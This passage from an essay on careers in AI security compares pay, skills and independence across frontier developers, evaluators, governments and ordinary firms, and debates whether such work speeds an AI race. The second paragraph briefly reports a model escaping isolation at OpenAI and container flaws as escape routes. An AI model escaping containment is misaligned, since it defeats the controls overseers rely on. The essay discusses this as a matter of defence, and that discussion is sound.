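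Common software extends this reach much further. In the invented example used earlier to illustrate the value formula, a security engineer at an ordinary company scored 0.025 and one at a frontier developer scored 0.3. If a software maintainer had a hundredth of the ordinary engineer's effect on each company, but 10,000 companies used the software, the maintainer's work would score 2.5. This assumes that the maintainer is as hard to replace as the ordinary engineer and that the companies install the fixes. Few projects are that important, and most flaws never lead to an attack.

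Some maintainers also protect frontier developers directly. Anthropic says the open-source projects it scanned underpin "much of our own infrastructure". It has disclosed flaws in the Linux operating system and in runc and Firecracker, which companies use to isolate programs from one another. The runc flaw could let an isolated program write files on the host machine. Developers need this kind of isolation when they test models that can hack, as the July escape at OpenAI showed. Even a runc maintainer with no contact with frontier developers could close a route that an escaping model might use.

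The value of work on common software therefore depends less on distance from a frontier developer than on how many important systems run the code, whether anyone else can repair it and whether its users will install the repair. More bug reports add little to an overloaded project, because AI already supplies more than its maintainers can read. A contributor who learns the code well enough to sort those reports, write safe patches and share responsibility for releases is much harder to replace.

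## Choosing a job: skills, pay, freedom and the risk of helping a race

Security professionals can only choose among open jobs, and the one that looks most valuable may be in the wrong city, require a clearance they lack, or trouble their conscience. Recent postings show what is on offer at five kinds of employer: frontier developers, evaluators and security start-ups, research and standards groups, governments, and ordinary companies that use AI.

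### Pay and requirements

Frontier developers mostly pay far more than is usual in the profession. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* puts the median American analyst's pay at $129,180 in May 2025, with the top tenth earning more than $199,850. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026), a job for people with at least eight years' experience, starts at $405,000, about twice that upper figure. Anthropic (2026) offers engineers with five years' experience $320,000 to $405,000. The range for OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* is wider. Google DeepMind's *Senior Security Engineer, Agentic Red Team, DeepMind* (2026), a job attacking the company's AI agents to find weaknesses, has a much lower base salary but adds a bonus and shares.

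Security jobs outside the developers include Apollo Research's *Security Engineer*, who protects an evaluator that tests models for most of the big developers. RAND's *AI Security Resident* leads technical and policy projects, remotely or in any of five American cities, according to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, advertised two posts in February at the same pay. NIST's *Senior Cyber Offense Specialist* (2026) is for people who can judge how useful a model would be to real attackers, and its *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026) involves testing AI agents and writing guidelines. British examples are the AI Security Institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* and, at an ordinary company, Lloyds Banking Group's *AI Security Engineering Lead* (2026).

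| Employer | Advertised salary | Experience wanted | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer: Anthropic | $320,000–405,000 | 5 years of software engineering on security-relevant systems | San Francisco, New York or Seattle |
| Frontier developer: OpenAI | $266,000–445,000 plus equity | No minimum number of years | The same three cities, or remote in the US |
| Frontier developer: Google DeepMind | $174,000–253,000 plus 15% bonus and equity | 5 years of attacking systems or AI models | Mountain View, New York or Zürich |
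| Evaluator: Apollo Research | $214,000–280,000, or £144,000–188,000 in London | 5 years in hands-on security | San Francisco or London, in person |
| Research group: RAND | $118,500–261,400 | Master's or PhD, plus 3–5 years | Five US cities, or remote in the US |
| Government: NIST | $121,785–197,200 | At least a year of specialised work at a senior grade | Washington or San Francisco, depending on the post |
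| Government: AI Security Institute | £65,000–145,000 | Strong software engineering; no long security record | London, with some posts possible in six other cities |
| Ordinary company: Lloyds Banking Group | £107,304–130,000 in London, £92,701–115,000 elsewhere | Senior security engineering, including AI systems | Five British cities |

These jobs all require five years' experience, but salaries start at $320,000 at Anthropic, $214,000 at the evaluator Apollo Research and $174,000 at Google DeepMind. Moving from a developer to an evaluator therefore doesn't always mean earning less, although bonuses and shares may change this ranking.

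Comparing jobs within London keeps living costs the same. Apollo Research's lowest salary there is almost the same as the AI Security Institute's highest. The institute also contributes nearly 29 per cent of base salary to a pension, but at the top level base salary is only about half of total pay. In June, the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, offered £45,505 to £51,465 for a two-year security post, less than half of what Lloyds pays. People who choose research or government work may give up a lot of money, and in London an ordinary bank can pay more than either.

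Jobs nearest the frontier don't always demand the most knowledge of AI. Apollo Research lists deep expertise in AI security as "explicitly not required", and neither of Anthropic's two software security posts requires experience of training models, though Google DeepMind's red team does want people who have already attacked language models. Lloyds, a bank, wants strong expertise in securing machine-learning systems and hands-on experience with the tools for building them. So a good cloud engineer might qualify to protect Anthropic's model weights without qualifying to protect a bank's chatbots.

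Clearance requirements rule out more people. CAISI's offence specialist needs a current TS/SCI clearance, which gives access to the US government's most sensitive intelligence, and the agency will not wait for a newcomer to get one. Britain's AI Security Institute sponsors new staff for clearance. Its job posting says they should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years, but its careers page gives two years or more as the usual requirement for the same level, so an applicant who has lived there for three years has reason to ask which applies. Some developers also value clearances. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist/Engineer, Model Threat Defense*, a job protecting models against copying, lists a current or past US clearance as a preferred qualification.

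Living elsewhere can also reduce pay. OpenAI's *Data Center Security Engineer* (2026) lists a range of $293,000 to $385,000 in San Francisco, Seattle or New York, and 20 per cent less in the lowest-paid locations. Even the lower range is well above the national median. Anthropic expects staff to be in its offices at least a quarter of the time, so an engineer with a family in Denver might manage the job by commuting for a week each month, though this would put some strain on everyone involved.

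### Secrecy, independence and what people learn

The next table compares conditions that rarely appear in a salary range. They are typical of each kind of employer, and individual jobs vary.

| Employer | Chance to publish | Pace of the work | Ties to developers | Knowledge hard to get elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Low | From urgent repairs to projects of several quarters | Salary and shares | How researchers use and move the weights |
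| Evaluator or start-up | Moderate | Depends on model launches and customers | Developers are often partners or customers | How several developers' models behave before release |
| Research or standards group | High | Months to years | Often needs developers' advice and cooperation | How to turn a threat into requirements others can follow |
| Government | Good for guidelines, poor for classified work | Can change with political leadership | Needs access to developers' models | What intelligence agencies know about attackers |
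| Ordinary company | Low | Follows the business and its regulators | Usually a customer | How AI tools fail in everyday use |

An engineer who strengthens one developer's network protects its weights immediately, but usually can't explain how to engineers elsewhere. This secrecy also makes it harder for the engineer to show a future employer what they have done. A published method can reach every developer, though that may take years or never happen. Developers' employees sometimes contribute to published methods. Keri Warr of Anthropic, for example, helped invent the published check for weights hidden in a model's answers.

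For people who want long projects, the team matters as well as the employer. OpenAI's *Principal Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* earns $347,000 to $490,000 and plans work over several quarters. Anthropic's *Security Labs Engineer* works on more ambitious ideas but in shorter projects, which usually last weeks. The team then hands each project to the staff who will run it, or stops and writes down what it learned. One idea is to build a fresh group of computers for each computing job and destroy it within hours, so that an intruder loses any foothold. The team also tests research on isolated networks.

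Most of these projects are likely to fail, and Anthropic warns applicants to be comfortable with a success rate of about 30 per cent. At that rate, someone who worked on six independent projects in a year would have about a 12 per cent chance of seeing none succeed. Chaver worried that developers' security staff concentrate on immediate needs and neglect protections that will be needed in a few years. Anthropic now has at least one team working on those longer-term protections, though the team is an experiment that the company could end.

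Shares make it harder to be independent, because an employee who owns them may lose money by reporting a danger that delays a launch. They also make it harder to leave, especially if the employee receives them over several years. OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, until a public outcry in May 2024 led it to stop. Someone who expects to need independence can decide in advance what would make them resign, save enough money to do so, and read the exit terms before accepting the job.

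Having worked at a developer can also hurt someone's prospects in government. In spring 2026, the Trump administration pushed out CAISI's director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. His successor, Chris Fall, took over in late April and had resigned by 20 July, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. Appointing a director is much more political than hiring an engineer, so Burns's removal is weak evidence about whether NIST would hire a former Anthropic engineer. But frequent changes in leadership can alter an agency's priorities before a long project is finished.

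Evaluators depend on developers too. Apollo Research says its security work exists to safeguard the trust of its "lab partners", and it also sells a product for monitoring AI agents that write code. Its staff are freer than OpenAI employees to criticise OpenAI, but Apollo could lose access to models if it angered the companies that supply them.

Most technical skills carry over between these employers. An engineer who can separate networks, manage credentials and investigate intrusions will be useful almost anywhere. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of information security analysts to grow by 21 per cent between 2025 and 2035, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations. But ordinary jobs are not especially secure. In ISC2 (2025), a survey of 16,029 security professionals, 36 per cent reported budget cuts and 24 per cent reported layoffs.

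It is much harder to learn how a developer works internally from outside. Only people who work there can see which security rules researchers try to get around, or what breaks when nobody may copy a model between data centres. This knowledge would help a standards writer avoid rules that developers will refuse to follow. But it becomes outdated as methods change, and confidentiality agreements may limit how much a former employee can tell a new employer. Two or three years at a developer could therefore be good preparation for outside work, as long as the worker then leaves.

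### Routes into the field

An infrastructure engineer may not need to retrain as a security specialist. Some people who advise on these careers think security depends on everyone who builds and runs a system, so an organisation with a good technology team and one security specialist may be safer than one with a security team and nobody else to maintain its systems. They think someone who already knows how to run large cloud systems should usually build on that skill.

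Recent vacancies support this advice for many jobs. The AI Security Institute cares more about engineering ability than "a long security CV" and expects recruits to learn on the job. Anthropic's senior post requires experience with security-relevant systems, which a cloud engineer may have gained without holding a security title. The advice is less useful for jobs that require rare knowledge. Security Labs wants people with deep knowledge of at least one field that most software engineers never work in, such as firmware, cryptography or formal methods (the use of mathematical proofs to check software).

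Several programmes let people try the field before they commit to a new career:

- Heron AI Security runs a four-month, mostly remote fellowship for experienced security professionals, who need no background in AI. Fellows work 8 to 30 hours a week and receive $1,000 to $2,000 for each stage they complete. The total is roughly 140 to 520 hours, so some people could do it alongside a job. Applications for the last advertised round closed in December 2025.
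- Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week for four months, or about $67,000 in total, and accepts people regardless of previous experience. They mostly use public models and aim to publish their results. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today* (2026) announces a group starting in January 2027, with a track for AI security. Applicants need strong Python programming but no PhD or experience of machine learning.
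- MATS, a research training programme, also welcomes technical researchers without experience of machine learning if they can show strong reasoning and research potential.
- Trail of Bits' *Machine Learning Security Research Fellow* is a one-year post at a security company, suitable for doctoral students or recent graduates.
- AISB, a one-week course on AI security held in Singapore in April 2026, is a much smaller commitment, though most participants paid for their own travel.

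Anthropic says that over 40 per cent of its first group of fellows went on to work there full time. It chose those fellows from many applicants, however, and some might have got jobs there without the fellowship. A fellow who uses only public models learns little about a developer's internal network. The programme is a better test of whether someone enjoys research than of whether they would be good at protecting model weights.

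Beginners have the hardest time finding work. In a survey of 947 security leaders and recruiters, reported in SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), 27 per cent found jobs needing at least 15 years' experience the hardest to fill, and only 4 per cent had much trouble filling entry-level ones. Automating the handling of routine alerts may reduce the number of entry-level jobs further. SANS also found that employers value professional certificates far more than degrees. But SANS sells courses and certificates, so a graduate should check what a particular employer wants before paying for one.

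### Whether joining a developer speeds a dangerous race

Some critics think that nobody who worries about advanced AI should work for a frontier developer, whatever the role. They argue that these companies mainly produce research that makes models more capable, and that none of them has a workable plan for controlling an AI smarter than people. The criticism also applies to safety staff, because their work may improve the product or give the company a reason to say it can safely continue. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback helped developers make models follow people's wishes, but it also helped make chatbots good enough to sell.

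The critics also reject two common reasons for joining anyway. Someone who hopes to raise the alarm from inside needs access to secrets, which companies tend to reserve for senior staff. An employee can usually blow the whistle only once, and may wait too long for evidence clear enough to convince outsiders. Someone who hopes to change the company's direction has to overcome pressure from investors and competitors. Several senior employees left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that its leaders would give safety enough priority. The critics recommend working in policy, government institutes or independent research groups instead.

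Defenders reply that jobs at the same company can have very different effects. A researcher who makes training more efficient speeds up development directly. Someone who prevents theft, tests models for dangerous abilities or monitors them may reduce risk by more than they add by speeding up progress, even if the company as a whole makes the world less safe. Access to the best models and the people who build them can make this work more effective.

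Another reply is that a careful developer at the frontier can set an example. Anthropic's first scaling policy, published in 2023, seems to have encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. This reply looks weaker in 2026, since Anthropic no longer commits to keeping the risks from its own models acceptable regardless of what its competitors do. A company that must stay near the frontier to influence its competitors may also copy their compromises.

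The weakest reply is that someone else would take the job anyway, because a replacement who would do the same harm would also do the same good. Both the benefit and the harm in the earlier formula are then multiplied by the same counterfactual share, which makes the choice matter less but doesn't change whether the job is harmful or useful overall. Replaceability changes that only when the next candidate would do the job differently, for instance by approving dangerous exceptions that a more careful person would refuse. There is also an ordinary moral objection to doing harmful work oneself, even when others are willing to do it.

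Unlike researchers, security staff do not usually make models more capable. They protect secrets that a rival could use to catch up, which also makes it more useful for a developer to slow down. A six-week pause adds little safety if a thief takes the model during that time and continues developing it elsewhere. However, good security doesn't make a developer pause, and a rival that can't steal a model may spend more on building its own.

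However, security staff can also make a dangerous project easier to run. OpenAI lists "enabling researchers" among the principles of its security team. If Anthropic's Security Labs finds a way to do research quickly on an isolated network, it will reduce the risk of theft, but it will also give the company one less reason to hold back on building its most powerful models.

How much security work speeds up a project depends on whether managers would otherwise delay the project until security improved. Suppose a developer postponed training a model for six weeks to improve the security of its weights. If 100 people did all the work that had to be finished during the delay, and the work divided perfectly among them, one more person would shorten the delay by about ten hours. One engineer is unlikely to have a larger effect, since training may also have to wait for other things. If the company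 would have trained the model on schedule regardless of its security, the same engineer would reduce the risk of theft without speeding up training.

Even a small acceleration of AI development could outweigh the security benefit if hasty development could do far more harm than a theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theft would do 1,000 units of harm and a catastrophe caused by hasty development would do 10,000. An engineer who reduces the chance of theft by one in 1,000 prevents one unit of harm on average. The job does more harm than good if it also raises the chance of the catastrophe by more than one in 10,000. Nobody can measure either effect that precisely, so people with the same facts can reasonably disagree.

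Security software that detects a spy copying files will also detect an employee copying evidence for a regulator. Engineers who build it can ask for a protected way to report dangers, access for outside investigators, and rules against using the monitoring to find critics. If managers refuse all of these, the system may protect the company from public scrutiny as well as from theft.

The objection about helping a race is therefore weaker for most security staff than for capability researchers, but it still applies. It is weakest for jobs that protect weights from theft, and stronger for jobs meant mainly to get a product out sooner. An applicant can learn something about where a job falls by asking what the company did the last time a security control was not ready for a launch. If it delayed the launch, its security staff have real influence, but finishing their work may also speed up the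 next launch. If it launched anyway, their work is less likely to speed up launches, but they may also have trouble protecting the company's systems.

Moving to an outside group reduces the moral problem but doesn't remove it. Evaluators help developers decide whether a model is ready for release, and a government that tests models may want its own country to win the race. People who write standards or build verification equipment can more plausibly claim to slow a race, because their work could help rivals agree on limits if it is adopted.

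### Three invented practitioners

**A cloud engineer with ten years' experience** lives in Seattle and runs a retailer's cloud systems. They have managed credentials and network rules for years, but have never had a job with "security" in its title.

They should first apply for the senior security post at Anthropic and the infrastructure post at OpenAI, both open to people in Seattle. Their experience fits the work, and they would probably be useful because many shared controls still need improvement. Anthropic's staff-level post is less realistic because it also requires deep security expertise and a record of leading complex security projects.

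The value of a security job depends heavily on the team. Limiting outbound traffic or improving the approval system for access to the weights affects every attempt to steal them over the network, unlike tidying up permissions for an internal expenses tool. If Anthropic offered an engineer only the expenses-tool work and Apollo Research offered a broad role protecting its test systems, the engineer should seriously consider moving to San Francisco for the Apollo job. Apollo Research's infrastructure and security team had three people when it advertised, so a fourth would enlarge it by a third. A security breach there would probably do less harm than the theft of a developer's weights, but the engineer could do much more to prevent one.

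If the engineer already worked for a cloud company that stores frontier weights, they might do more good by moving to the team that protects the machines holding those weights than by joining a developer. If they concluded that helping any frontier developer was wrong, they should look for work at standards groups or companies that build verification equipment, and accept that they might earn less.

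**A former government hacker who cannot move** spent twelve years finding and exploiting software flaws for an American intelligence agency. They live in San Antonio, Texas, where they care for a parent, and still have a current TS/SCI clearance.

Location rules out several jobs that would suit their skills. Anthropic's *Offensive Security Research Engineer, Safeguards* role is for vulnerability researchers but is on site in San Francisco. Security Labs also values experience of attacking systems, but its staff spend more time than usual in the same office. CAISI's offence job fits best but is in Washington.

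RAND's remote residency is probably the best choice for this person if they have a master's degree. They could use what they know about state attackers to test whether proposed protections would stop them, and their knowledge of real operations would be hard to replace. They would have to check what they were allowed to publish, since secrecy obligations continue after a government job ends. Without a master's degree, they could ask about RAND's lower-level residencies, at least one of which is open to people with a bachelor's degree, according to RAND.

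OpenAI's remote infrastructure post would better suit someone who has also built and maintained large systems. An expert at finding flaws in a network may be only ordinary at running one for thousands of colleagues. If a new round opens, a Heron fellowship could help the hacker test this without leaving home or giving up paid work.

They could also help maintain a widely used program that isolates software, such as runc. Volunteers do this work from anywhere, and someone who can quickly recognise a dangerous flaw would be very useful to an overloaded project. It is hard to find someone to pay for this work, but funding from a grant or an employer that relies on the program could make it their best option.

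If the same person lived in Washington, CAISI would move to the top of the list for as long as their clearance remained valid, provided the agency was hiring and its leadership seemed stable enough. Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Detection & Response* job also lists Washington among its locations and would suit someone who knows how intruders try to hide. A hacker who no longer had a clearance could still apply for that job, but not for the offence job at CAISI.

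A recent graduate who studied computing in Manchester writes good Python but has no professional experience. They can't yet get most of the jobs in the salary table.

They should apply for fellowships and ordinary engineering jobs at the same time. If they applied to five programmes and had an independent 5 per cent chance at each, they would have only about a 23 per cent chance of getting any place, so an ordinary job is more likely. The best ordinary jobs are those where experienced colleagues teach them to run and repair real systems, even if the employer has nothing to do with frontier AI. A job spent mostly sorting alerts may teach them less and disappear sooner.

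The AI Security Institute could be an exception. Its lowest pay level for security engineers starts at £65,000, and it values engineering ability and potential over a long record in security. Some of its posts can be based in Salford, next to Manchester. But its advertised hiring round closed in July, and a new graduate would compete with people who had already built and maintained complex products.

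A strong record outside paid work would change the advice most. Anthropic's Security Labs says it would give more weight to maintaining an open-source project that other people rely on than to years of employment. If the graduate had done this, they might apply there directly, provided they could get a visa and move to San Francisco. A graduate in the United States could also apply for one of RAND's lower-level residencies.

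Beliefs about timing matter more for the graduate than for the other two. With five years of ordinary experience, the graduate would be eligible for many of these jobs in about 2031. If AI systems automate most of this work before then, five years of preparing for a frontier developer may not lead to a job there. A graduate who expects this should choose work that is useful within months, such as repairing common software or a short research project. One who expects slower change can spend several years learning in an ordinary job.
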